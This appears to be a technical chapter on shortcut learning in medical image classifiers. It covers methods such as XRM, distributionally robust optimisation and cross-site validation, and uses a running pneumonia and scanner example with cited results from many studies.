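FEED is a later method for making the first model depend more reliably on the shortcut. It uses the same loss as the first network in Learning from Failure, but trains only on the examples that currently seem to fit the shortcut, and updates this selection after every pass through the data. It can work even when the shortcut predicts the label less well than the invariant feature, but it still assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn.

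The other method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), changes the labels during training. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) train two networks, each on a random half of the data. If one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM may replace that example's label with the wrong prediction. With two classes, the probability of replacement is 2p − 1, where p is the network's confidence, so it is 80% when p = 0.9. As training continues, both the labels and the networks increasingly reflect the shortcut. XRM then puts every example that either network misclassifies, judged by its original label, into one environment and the rest into another.

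They tested XRM followed by group DRO on four versions of the coloured digits.

| Invariant feature | How often it matches the label in training | How often the shortcut does | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% |

XRM does better than ERM when the invariant feature is the harder one to learn (shape) and worse when it is the easier one (colour), regardless of which feature predicts the label better. The exact numbers are less reliable. The first and last rows have the same pooled training data, and a classifier that scores 85% in the last row by following colour would score 10% in the first, not 37%. The training runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the researchers chose the settings.

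### Distributionally robust optimisation without groups

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst-case risk over every distribution Q within a chosen radius of the training distribution P, without trying to identify the shortcut. The adversarial augmentation of Volpi and colleagues does this with a distance that lets images change. In the version described here, Q can only reweight the existing patients, and a larger radius allows more uneven weights. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, aim to protect unidentified subpopulations, and prove that this sometimes requires more data than ordinary training.

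A common version sets a maximum weight instead of a radius. No patient may count for more than 1/α times their usual share, so the worst case is the average loss among the fraction α of patients with the highest losses. This average, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is an upper bound on the average loss in any group that makes up at least α of the data, so a smaller α protects smaller groups.

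If a penalty β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far Q departs from P, replaces the ball, each patient's worst-case weight is proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\beta}$, where $\ell_i$ is the patient's loss. Wang and colleagues use this formula within each of their environments. With β = 1, a patient with a loss of 2.2 counts about 7 times as much as one with a loss of 0.2. With β = 0.5 the ratio is about 55, and with a very large β it is close to 1.

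The weights depend only on the loss, whatever the reason for it. In the running example, the group that most needs protection is the sick patients on the fixed scanner, who make up 6% of the total. Setting α to 0.06 covers them, but it also covers every other group of that size, including patients whose lungs suggest the wrong diagnosis. With the log loss, the best solution is then to give every patient a 50% probability of pneumonia. This holds for any α up to 0.31, which is twice the error rate of the best rule.

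Counting errors directly does not help. The error rate among the worst-off share α is the overall error rate divided by α, capped at 100%. The combined rule makes fewer errors overall than the lung rule, so it never does worse by this measure, and DRO does not favor dropping the shortcut. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) raises this objection for a broad class of reweighting balls, where DRO can produce the classifier that fits the training distribution.

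The benchmark results of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9% on Waterbirds and from 67.9% to 68.0% on MNLI, though it gained 17 points on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the highest-loss examples included many from other groups, and which examples were selected kept changing during training. Just Train Twice also did worse when it updated its list of mistakes more often, with worst-group accuracy of 77.1% for updates every 10 passes through the data and 88.6% for updates every 50.

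As with adversarial augmentation, the right radius depends on how different the new site is. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a radius smaller than the true shift did not fully protect the model from that shift, while a much larger one increased the error because the model was trained to handle too many distributions. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes choosing a practical set of distributions as an open problem.

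### Group labels in the validation set

All these methods have settings to choose, such as λ, α or the length of the first training run. In the running example, tuning λ for average accuracy would select a value below 3.1 and give back the ordinary classifier, because the combined rule makes fewer mistakes on held-out patients than the lung rule. Tuning for worst-group accuracy would select the lung rule, which is 75% accurate in every group, but computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing which scanner took each validation image.

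Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters. The table shows worst-group test accuracy with each way of choosing the settings.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

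Most of the benefit disappears without group labels. Few labels are needed, since Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. Labelling a hundred images takes little work, but someone has to know the shortcut first. A hospital that knows it might do better to record the scanner for its training images and use rebalancing.

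Using group labels to select models is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final model for every method it compares by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, even when the method trains without them. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but doesn't show how they would perform for a developer who has no group labels. *NeuronTune* (2025) treats the case with no group labels as a separate problem, "unsupervised spurious bias mitigation".

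A few group labels do not guarantee a good choice of model either. In *ShakyPrepend* (2026), tuning for the worst group worked with 26,000 training examples, but with 260 it sometimes gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning for the total loss. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that trying many settings makes one more likely to fit the few minority validation examples by chance. On one dataset in that study, choosing a model using group labels from an automatic tool instead of the true ones was about as good as choosing at random.

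XRM uses no human group labels at either stage. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings for its two networks that change the most training labels by the end of training. They then use XRM's own environments to group the validation data for tuning the final model. Worst-group accuracy averaged 80.4% across Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and a dataset of toxic online comments, compared with 80.5% for group DRO with human labels. Just Train Twice scored 76.2% with group labels for validation and 58.9% without.

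This is an advance for a developer who believes the shortcut is easy to learn, but the number of changed labels is a good guide only if the networks' confident mistakes come from the shortcut. If colour is the invariant feature, selecting by the same count favours networks that rely on colour, and the final model learns to ignore colour.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains the first model fully, which avoids having to decide when to stop. The network then fits nearly all its training images, but it has memorised the exceptions to the shortcut individually, so its predictions for them should be more fragile. Kumar blurs every training image and records which predictions change. On Waterbirds, the prediction changed for about 70% of images in the two minority groups, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% in the majority groups. Kumar then balances the data by class and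 by whether the prediction changed. This raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

The evidence so far comes from one training run on one dataset. Choosing blur may also depend on knowing the shortcut, since blur removes fine detail from the bird but leaves the colour and broad shapes of the background. On chest X-rays, the same blur could erase faint shadows, and the method would then flag patients with subtle disease, regardless of which scanner was used.

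## Testing robustness without a second site

Whatever the training method, the only patients available for testing come from the hospital that supplied the training data. Neither a random held-out test set nor cross-validation on those patients can expose a shortcut.

In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) show how badly such tests can mislead. They studied a public collection of children's chest X-rays that comes with a fixed test set, and trained a classifier on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on sick and healthy children) was 0.992 in cross-validation on the training images, but 0.496 on the fixed test set, which is no better than chance. Some published studies of this collection pool all the images and split them again at random, so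 their scores may reflect the same shortcut.

### Models with equal scores

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason to distrust internal scores. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave very differently elsewhere.

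In the running example, the combined rule is the best available, so with enough data every training run learns it. Suppose instead that the hospital used its portable scanner for every pneumonia patient and nobody else, and that the lung signs were unmistakable. The lung rule and the scanner rule would both score 100%, and the network's random starting weights could determine which one it learned. D'Amour and colleagues trace this kind of failure to a lack of overlap.

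They trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Copies that did better on the ordinary photographs did not reliably do better on the pixelated ones.

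One experiment tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Their AUROC varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was smaller (287 images against 3,712), but this did not explain the difference. Two of the copies had similar calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

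The copy with the best internal score can do worse on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), among networks trained on coloured digits with many wrong labels, those that did better on the training distribution did worse on shifted data. The pattern disappeared when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels. A developer should therefore train several copies with different seeds, run each robustness test on all of them, and report the spread.

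### Holding out a ward, a device or a year

The developer can train on all wards but one, test on the remaining ward, and repeat this for each ward, instead of splitting patients at random. The developer then trains the final classifier on all the data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call this internal-external cross-validation when the groups are centres, regions or studies. Their example is a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients. Its developers held out each of nine UK regions in turn, and the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

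Collins and colleagues prefer this to setting one group aside permanently, which wastes data and tempts developers to try other splits until one looks good. They also advise against a single split by date during development. Training on the older years may produce a model that reflects outdated care, while training on the newer years leaves only patients from the older years for testing.

A split by date can still show whether a classifier would have kept working as the hospital changed. *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model*, a study on predicting whether a blood culture will grow bacteria, used records from 2022 and 2023 for development and records from January to September 2024 for testing. The researchers used only the earlier records to fill in missing values, choose settings, calibrate the main model and set its threshold. They also ran a test that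 excluded returning patients, since the same person can appear in both periods.

Holding out whole groups can reveal a failure that does not show up in random splits. In one set of student records in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026), a linear model had an R-squared of 0.242 under random splits, explaining 24% of the variation in the outcome. With a whole group held out, R-squared fell to −0.097, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Overfitting explains little of this drop, because R-squared was only 0.105 higher on the training data than on random test data. In a second dataset, the differences between random and group splits and between training and test data were both small.

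The choice of held-out group determines which failures the test can detect. Suppose the hospital in the running example trains on its fixed scanner and tests on its portable one. Scanner type never varies in training, so the network cannot learn it as a sign of pneumonia. The test shows whether the lung signs carry over to portable images, but not how a classifier trained on both scanners would perform at a hospital that uses them differently. Holding out a ward with its own scanner policy is a better test of that. If one ward images everyone at the bedside, the combined rule misclassifies 25% of its patients, compared with 15.5% across the hospital.

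Holding out a device is still worthwhile even for a classifier built on a large pretrained model. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), features from most of the pretrained models grouped tissue images by scanner rather than by specimen. UNI's features looked unaffected by the scanner in a two-dimensional plot, but numerical tests showed that its robustness could also be improved.

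The held-out group should also differ from the training data about as much as the hospital where the classifier will be used does. *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance* compares ways of splitting chemical datasets. Some methods put the test compounds much closer to the training data than the compounds in an external benchmark were, and their scores were too optimistic. Splits that held out whole clusters of similar compounds had almost no such bias.

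A developer can measure how much two groups of images differ by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. Vangala and colleagues did this with features from a pretrained network. The AUROC was 0.542 for their own split of the training images, which kept each patient's images together, and 0.697 for the training images against the official test set. For healthy children alone, the AUROC against the official test set was 0.898. If the AUROC for a held-out ward is near 0.5, testing on that ward is probably little better than testing on random patients.

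The same comparison works with unlabelled images from the new hospital. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) use unlabelled records from the target site to estimate a model's risk there. They have to assume that P(Y | X) is the same at both sites and that the training data cover the kinds of patient seen at the target site.

### Changing the association in the test set

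A hospital that recorded which scanner each patient had can imitate hospitals with other scanner policies by resampling its test patients. Suppose the test set has 1,000 patients in the usual proportions: 240 sick and 140 well patients on the portable scanner, and 60 sick and 560 well patients on the fixed one. To remove the association between scanner and pneumonia, the developer keeps the 60 sick patients on the fixed scanner and the 140 well patients on the portable one, then randomly draws 60 of the 240 sick patients on the portable scanner and 140 of the 560 well patients on the fixed one. This leaves 400 patients, of whom 30% have pneumonia, as before. Other mixes give the rest of this table.

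| Portable scans among sick and well patients | Test patients left | Accuracy, combined rule | Accuracy, lung rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (as in training) | 1,000 | 84.5% | 75% |
| 65% and 35% | 571 | 78.5% | 75% |
| 50% and 50% | 400 | 72.5% | 75% |
| 35% and 65% | 307 | 66.5% | 75% |
| 20% and 80% | 250 | 60.5% | 75% |

The combined rule's accuracy falls in a straight line while the lung rule's stays flat, and the two are equal when about 56% of sick patients and 44% of well ones get portable scans. The developer can then ask people who know the new hospital which side of that point it is likely to fall on.

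*DeconDTN-Toolkit* automates this test for text. It measures the association by

$$\alpha=\frac{P(Y=1\mid C=1)}{P(Y=1\mid C=0)}.$$

The researchers trained ordinary classifiers with α at about 1/4 and tested them with α from 1/10 to 10. A straight line in log α predicted worst-group accuracy with an R-squared of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three main datasets. Worst-group accuracy on data with the training association did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the association had reversed. That comparison used only five training runs per dataset, too few to rule out a correlation, but the result agrees with what D'Amour and colleagues found in their 50 image networks.

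The close fit to a line results largely from the test's design. A fixed classifier has a fixed accuracy for each combination of label and source, and resampling changes only the weight of each combination. Since both labels and both sources are equally common in these tests, overall accuracy is an exact linear function of α/(1 + α). Over the range tested, α/(1 + α) is nearly linear in log α, with an R-squared of about 0.99.

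By the same reasoning, accuracy within a single combination of label and source should not change. The trend would therefore be hard to explain unless the "worst group" in this result is something broader, such as all texts from one source.

The slope is still useful, because a steep line means the classifier depends heavily on the confounder. But the line applies to a real hospital only if images with a given label and scanner look the same there. To find the hospital's place on the line, we also need its value of α, which we can get only from labelled records or knowledge of its policies. The published experiments cover one yes-or-no confounder and one direction of association in training, and *DeconDTN-Toolkit* advises simulating both directions.

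With many recorded variables, a developer can match patients instead of filling every cell. Badgeley and colleagues paired each of the 207 fracture images in their test set with the most similar image without a fracture. The AUROC was 0.77 with random pairing and 0.76 after matching on age and sex, so a developer who checked only those two variables would have found nothing wrong. It fell to 0.67 after matching on all the patient variables, and to chance only after matching on the hospital variables as well.

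The model's performance may have fallen to chance partly because it had limited information to learn from. It was trained on 572 fracture images, shrunk to 299 pixels across, and the final classifier used only ten numbers to summarise each one, so fine detail of the bone may have been lost before classification.

### Predicting the label without the anatomy

A developer who doesn't know which confounder to vary can measure how well supposedly irrelevant information predicts the label. This is easiest with the records alone. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* describes an attempt to predict heart attacks from the electrocardiogram machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. Badgeley and colleagues predicted hip fracture from hospital variables with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 from the images. Such a result shows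 that a strong shortcut exists, but not that the image model uses it.

Ong Ly and colleagues developed a version that needs no records. They put the pixels of every X-ray in random order, with a new order for each image on every pass through the data, and trained a second network on the result. Shuffling destroys every shape but keeps the histogram, which is the number of pixels at each brightness. For text, they shuffled the words and the letters within them. If the second network beats chance on shuffled test images, something other than anatomy predicts the label. They subtract that advantage from the ordinary network's score:

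$$\text{estimated external AUROC}=\text{source AUROC}-\text{shuffled AUROC}+0.5.$$

For MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, this gives 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72 (published as 0.73 because of rounding). The ordinary network's actual AUROC on Stanford's CheXpert images was 0.73. The table shows some of the other results.

| Training data | Source | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual, elsewhere |
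|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 (CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 (MIMIC-CXR) |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Average of all nine training sets | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Internal scores were 0.20 too high on average, and the estimates were 0.04 too low. The second average slightly understates the error in the estimates because errors in opposite directions cancel. Their mean absolute error was about 0.05. Guessing 0.68 for every dataset would have given a mean absolute error of about 0.06, since the external scores all lay between 0.58 and 0.77. But choosing 0.68 depends on already knowing the external scores, and the estimates do carry some information about individual datasets. Their correlation with the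 external scores is roughly 0.65, while the internal scores have a slightly negative correlation with them.

The estimate for electrocardiograms was 0.18 too low. One of the two diagnoses was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces larger voltages, and shuffling preserves their size. The network trained on shuffled electrocardiograms also reached 0.60 on shuffled recordings from elsewhere, against an average of 0.52 across all the datasets, so some of what it had learned was probably real. For CheXpert, the plain internal score was more accurate than the estimate. It was too high by 0.02 and 0.03 on the two external datasets, while the estimate was too low by 0.05 and 0.04.

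In the running example, suppose the portable scanner changes image brightness, which survives shuffling, while the lung signs do not. A network that uses both has an AUROC of 0.88, and one trained on shuffled images, which can use only brightness, gets 0.80. The formula then gives an estimated external AUROC of 0.58. This is a little below the true AUROC of 0.625 at a hospital where scanner and disease are unrelated, but well above the true AUROC of 0.28 at a hospital with the opposite policy. The estimate is thus closer to performance when a shortcut stops working than when it reverses, and Ong Ly and colleagues warn that it is not a strict lower bound.

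The developer also has to train the shuffled network in the same way as the real one. If the developer used rebalancing weights and got a classifier that relies only on the lungs, its AUROC is 0.75 at every hospital in the family. Subtracting the score of a shuffled network trained without weights would give an estimate of 0.45, far below the true value. With the weights, the shuffled network learns nothing from the scanner, and the estimate is 0.75. A badly tuned shuffled network causes the opposite error, making the classifier look more robust than it is.

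Shuffling can detect only shortcuts that change the histogram, such as contrast settings or a ruler or wire in the picture. If one scanner prints its text at the top left and another prints the same text at the top right, the shuffled images look alike, even though an ordinary network can easily tell the originals apart. Shuffling also hides differences in patient tilt or shoulder position.

In such cases, Ong Ly and colleagues suggest replacing the shuffle with another transformation, such as masking the lungs in a pneumonia task. *Mask of truth* (2024) tests this kind of masking and finds that networks classify chest X-rays well enough from irrelevant regions to give strong evidence of shortcuts. The performance results for glaucoma showed no sign of shortcuts, but masking cannot rule out a shortcut inside the relevant region, because a network can use the right part of the eye and still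 rely on the wrong feature there.

### When another hospital has the same shortcut

Testing at a second hospital may not settle the matter, because the combined rule will score as well there as at the first if both hospitals use their portable scanners for the same kind of patient.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one set of sources and X-rays of patients without it from another, as the developers of several published models had done. On data from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The remaining half may not all have come from signs of disease, because networks could recognise patients' sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both the internal and external images, and differences in how patients were positioned also carried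 over. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of COVID-19. They did not measure that share directly, so the split is uncertain, but no one could have worked it out from the external score alone.

In one check that needs no second site, they swapped the letters that mark left and right between an image with COVID-19 and one without, and compared the change in the network's output with the change from swapping random patches of the same size. Swapping the letters had a significantly larger effect. D'Amour and colleagues call this type of test a contrastive evaluation. It can show that a classifier relies on a particular feature even if that feature predicts the label at every hospital the developer can get data from, but someone has to suspect the feature first.

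### Wording the claim

Collins and colleagues object to calling any model "validated", because the word suggests that the model is approved for use when it may mean only that someone tested it. Performance varies between places and periods, so they recommend evaluating the model separately in each population where a hospital intends to use it. A developer with one site should name the population and the test in any claim about the model's performance.

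| Test | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|
| Random held-out patients | Performance on similar patients at this hospital, while its practices stay the same |
| Later year held out | Performance at this hospital in that year |
| Each ward or scanner held out | Performance of this training method on wards or scanners of this hospital that were new to the model |
| Association varied | Expected performance where only the use of the recorded scanners differs |
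| Shuffled images | A rough estimate of external AUROC, assuming that shortcuts show up in the histogram |

The third row refers to the training method because the final classifier, trained on all wards, is not one of the models the developer tested. If the method is underspecified, the final classifier could behave differently from all of them.

Even a test on separate hospitals may be only partly external. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* held out each of seven hospitals in turn, and the average AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.684. All seven were in one Chinese province and shared a surveillance protocol, laboratory workflow and data collection period, so the researchers called the test "quasi-external validation". Wards of a single hospital usually have even more in common, so it would be wrong to call a test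 on a held-out ward "external".

Papers also need to report the test conditions with the score. In the study by Vangala and colleagues, eight pretrained networks differed by only 0.026 in AUROC, and the 95% interval for each was about ±0.02. Replacing the default decision threshold with one chosen on validation data changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether it reflects the model, the threshold or the choice of test patients.

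A fair summary of the combined rule in the running example might be: "The classifier was 84.5% accurate on held-out patients from the hospital that supplied its training data. When we resampled those patients so that scanner type was unrelated to pneumonia, accuracy fell to 72.5%. We have not tested it at another hospital."

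## What data from further sites add

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, note that collaborations between medical institutions take years of planning and complex work to standardise the records. It therefore helps a developer to know beforehand how much data from another hospital are likely to improve the classifier. In published comparisons, the effect ranges from a clear loss to a gain of 0.16 in AUROC.

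### One hospital against fifteen

Adding a hospital usually adds patients, and more patients can help even if they all come from one place. In *A multicenter clinical AI system study for detection and diagnosis*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of more hospitals from that of more patients by keeping the number of cases the same. Their system sorts liver lesions on CT scans into seven types. They trained one version on 3,167 cases from a single large hospital and another on 3,167 from 15 hospitals, then tested both at three further hospitals. The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals.

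| Test hospital | Trained on one hospital | Trained on fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Zhangzhou | 84.6% (82.1–87.1) | 89.1% (87.0–91.2) |
| Quzhou | 81.0% (78.2–83.8) | 82.6% (79.7–85.4) |
| Ningbo | 80.1% (76.9–83.3) | 81.3% (77.9–84.4) |

The average gain is 2.4 percentage points, and most of it comes from Zhangzhou. At the other two hospitals, the intervals overlap so much that the true gain could be zero. The full system, which used all 6,901 training patients from the 15 hospitals, averaged 85.2%, less than one percentage point above the smaller 15-hospital version. So in this study, drawing cases from more hospitals seems to have helped at least as much as adding cases from the same hospitals, though both effects are small.

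### When one-site models fail elsewhere

In *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024) found a much larger problem when they used medical records to predict which severely ill patients would survive a slow, continuous form of dialysis. A model trained at UCLA's hospital system had an AUROC of 0.835 there and 0.633 at Cedars-Sinai, which is also in Los Angeles. The model trained at Cedars-Sinai also did well there and worse at UCLA, so neither model transferred well.

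A model trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.796 at Cedars-Sinai, 0.16 higher than the UCLA model. At UCLA it reached only 0.770, lower than the UCLA model, although the test patients were not exactly the same as before. It may have done worse there partly because it could use only the inputs that both hospitals recorded. At Cedars-Sinai, the researchers had to fill in missing inputs for the UCLA model, so its poor result there may not be entirely due to shortcuts. Because the pooled model was trained on data from both hospitals, its scores do not show how it would do at a third.

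The same limitation affects *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026), which predicts whether an antibiotic will work before the laboratory result arrives. It uses 7.5 million results from four US medical centres. Models trained only at Stanford performed unevenly at the other centres, and the largest fall in AUROC shown is from 0.838 to 0.738, for vancomycin at East Carolina University Health. Models trained on all four centres, with the centre as an input, had a median AUROC of 0.765 across 28 combinations of antibiotic and centre.

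These figures do not measure the gain from pooling, because the Stanford and pooled models were tested on different patients. The researchers tested the Stanford models on everyone at each outside centre, but the pooled models on only a held-out fifth. At Mass General Brigham, the median test set had 18,869 cultures for the Stanford models and 3,729 for the pooled models. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues say that a fair comparison would need the same patients. They also found that splitting the data by date instead of at random lowered AUROC by about 0.04, as much as some reported gains from adding hospitals.

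### When one-site models transfer well

In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a model at each of two Boston hospitals and tested it at the other. The AUROC was 0.927 in one direction and 0.968 in the other. A model trained and tested on data from both hospitals also had an AUROC of 0.968.

The task explains much of this success. Annotators labelled each patient's note by whether its author affirmed a diagnosis of heart failure, and the model's strongest inputs included the phrases "congestive heart failure" and "no CHF". These phrases mean the same thing at both hospitals. Because the label comes from reading the note, changing hospitals is close to covariate shift, where a second training site adds little.

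In *ActiTect*, Bertram, Ophey and colleagues (2026) used wrist-worn motion sensors to detect a disorder in which people act out their dreams. They trained a model on 78 people at one German centre. Its AUROC was 0.96 in cross-validation, 0.86 on 31 new people from the same centre, 0.84 at Oxford and 0.94 at a Danish centre. Most of the drop already appeared in the new people from the same centre, which points to overfitting on a small sample rather than a site-specific shortcut.

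Bertram and colleagues then trained models on data from several centres and tested each on the centre left out. The AUROC was 0.82 at Oxford and 0.83 at the Danish centre, no better than the one-site model. When they excluded patients who already had Parkinson's disease, the multi-centre models scored 0.85 at Oxford and 0.97 at the Danish centre, and the one-site model scored 0.84 and 0.97. The Danish figures are uncertain because that test set had only three healthy people.

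All these centres used the same sensor with the same settings, and a sleep expert helped design the inputs. Both choices leave fewer site-specific signals for a model to rely on. A developer with inputs like these has less reason to seek more training sites than one who trains a network on raw X-rays from several makes of scanner.

### How a second hospital can make the classifier worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray classifiers on one hospital's public collection, then on that collection plus a second hospital's, and tested both versions on images from both hospitals. Four collections and nine labels gave 108 comparisons. In 47 of them (43%), adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across four groups (the sick and the well patients at each hospital). When the researchers kept the total number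 of training images the same, the share rose to 51%. This is surprising because only the second version had trained on images from both test hospitals.

Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to differences between datasets in how common each disease is. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of MIMIC images but 1.3% of NIH images, and oedema (fluid in the lungs) in 26% of CheXpert images but 1.2% of PadChest images. Once a developer pools data from several hospitals, a network can therefore use an X-ray's source, which it recognises easily, to help predict the label. This is impossible with data from one hospital, because every image has the same source.

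Leaving the portable scanner aside, suppose the hospital in the running example adds an equal number of patients from a clinic where 10% have pneumonia, compared with 30% at the hospital. Among patients whose lungs look infected, 56% have pneumonia at the hospital and 25% at the clinic. With a cut-off of 0.5, a network that can tell which site a patient came from flags those with infected-looking lungs at the hospital and nobody at the clinic.

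| Group | Accuracy, trained on the hospital alone | Accuracy, trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, sick | 75% | 75% |
| Hospital, well | 75% | 75% |
| Clinic, sick | 75% | 0% |
| Clinic, well | 75% | 100% |

Worst-group accuracy falls from 75% to zero, even though overall accuracy at the clinic rises from 75% to 90%. The pooled classifier makes the fewest errors possible at both training sites. But it would miss every case of pneumonia at a third hospital with the clinic's make of scanner and the first hospital's prevalence.

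Pooling can also lower worst-group accuracy without any shortcut. A network that could not recognise the source would give infected-looking lungs a 43% probability of pneumonia, the average for the pooled data. This is below the cut-off, so the network would flag nobody at either site. Lowering the cut-off would solve that problem. A cut-off that is too high harms sick patients at both sites, while a shortcut harms only the groups it misclassifies. Compton and colleagues found that in 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whom the source alone would classify correctly and fell for the rest, which supports the shortcut explanation. The cut-off may still have contributed, since median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16.

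Differences in prevalence do not always cause harm. Adding a hospital nearly always improved detection of enlarged hearts, although their frequency ranged from 2.5% to 17% across hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see than pneumonia, so the network relies less on the shortcut. This fits Gowda and colleagues' finding that networks relied more on the hospital when the true signs were harder to learn.

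The developer knows which site each image came from, so they can use the rebalancing methods for a recorded confounder, with the site as C. Compton and colleagues equalised prevalence by discarding images. This often helped, but some balanced models still had lower worst-group accuracy than models trained on one hospital's images.

### Choosing which hospitals to ask

If the developer knows where the classifier will be used, the best source of extra data is probably a similar hospital. Let δ(P, Q) measure how far a distribution P is from the target hospital's distribution Q, and suppose that n₁ of the n training patients come from source 1 and the rest from source 2. For the family of measures that Shen and colleagues use, called f-divergences, the mixture satisfies

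$$\delta(P_{\text{mix}},Q)\le\frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta(P_1,Q)+\Big(1-\frac{n_1}{n}\Big)\delta(P_2,Q).$$

If 1,000 patients come from the target hospital and 9,000 from elsewhere, the first term is zero and the bound is 90% of the other source's distance. The developer has ten times as many patients as the target hospital alone provides, but the combined group may represent the target less well. The classifier improves only if the larger sample helps more than the poorer match hurts.

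Shen and colleagues study US intensive care units, where data from 11 hospitals could be added to data from a reference hospital. Trying every combination would mean training 2,047 models. They suggest using a small sample from each candidate to estimate its distance from the target, then adding the nearest hospitals first. A distance based only on images could miss an important difference between hospitals that produce similar images but scan different kinds of patients.

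The type of hospital can also matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) predicted death within two weeks for 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Training on all seven raised AUROC by about 0.04 on average at both academic and community hospitals. A model trained only on community hospitals raised it slightly more at those hospitals, by 0.05, but that difference is small compared with the variation in the results. Fine-tuning did clearer harm, steadily worsening performance at the academic hospitals as the amount of community data increased.

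A developer who does not know which hospitals will use the classifier needs data from hospitals that differ from one another. One hospital with a different policy on portable scanners could expose the shortcut, but removing it with invariant risk minimisation may require more sites than there are spurious dimensions.

### Unlabelled images and local statistics

Hospitals may find it easier to share images than diagnoses. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) pretrained a network on unlabelled X-rays from two sources by teaching it to match altered copies of the same image. They then froze the network, trained a final layer on pneumonia labels from one source, and tested it on a third source. Its AUROC was about 0.095 higher than that of a network pretrained only on ImageNet photographs.

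No version of the network was pretrained on X-rays from the first hospital alone, so this gain does not measure the value of the second hospital's images. X-rays from any hospital might have helped as much. One of the test sets, from a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), is also not fully independent, because the competition's organisers took the images from the NIH collection and had radiologists relabel them.

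Bouaziz and Chebouba also used an adversary to try to remove information about the source from the features. A simple classifier could identify the source from the features 98.9% of the time before this step and 85.0% of the time after it. However, average AUROC on the RSNA images fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and AUROC varied far more between runs. These results support collecting images from several hospitals more than they support removing the differences between those hospitals' images.

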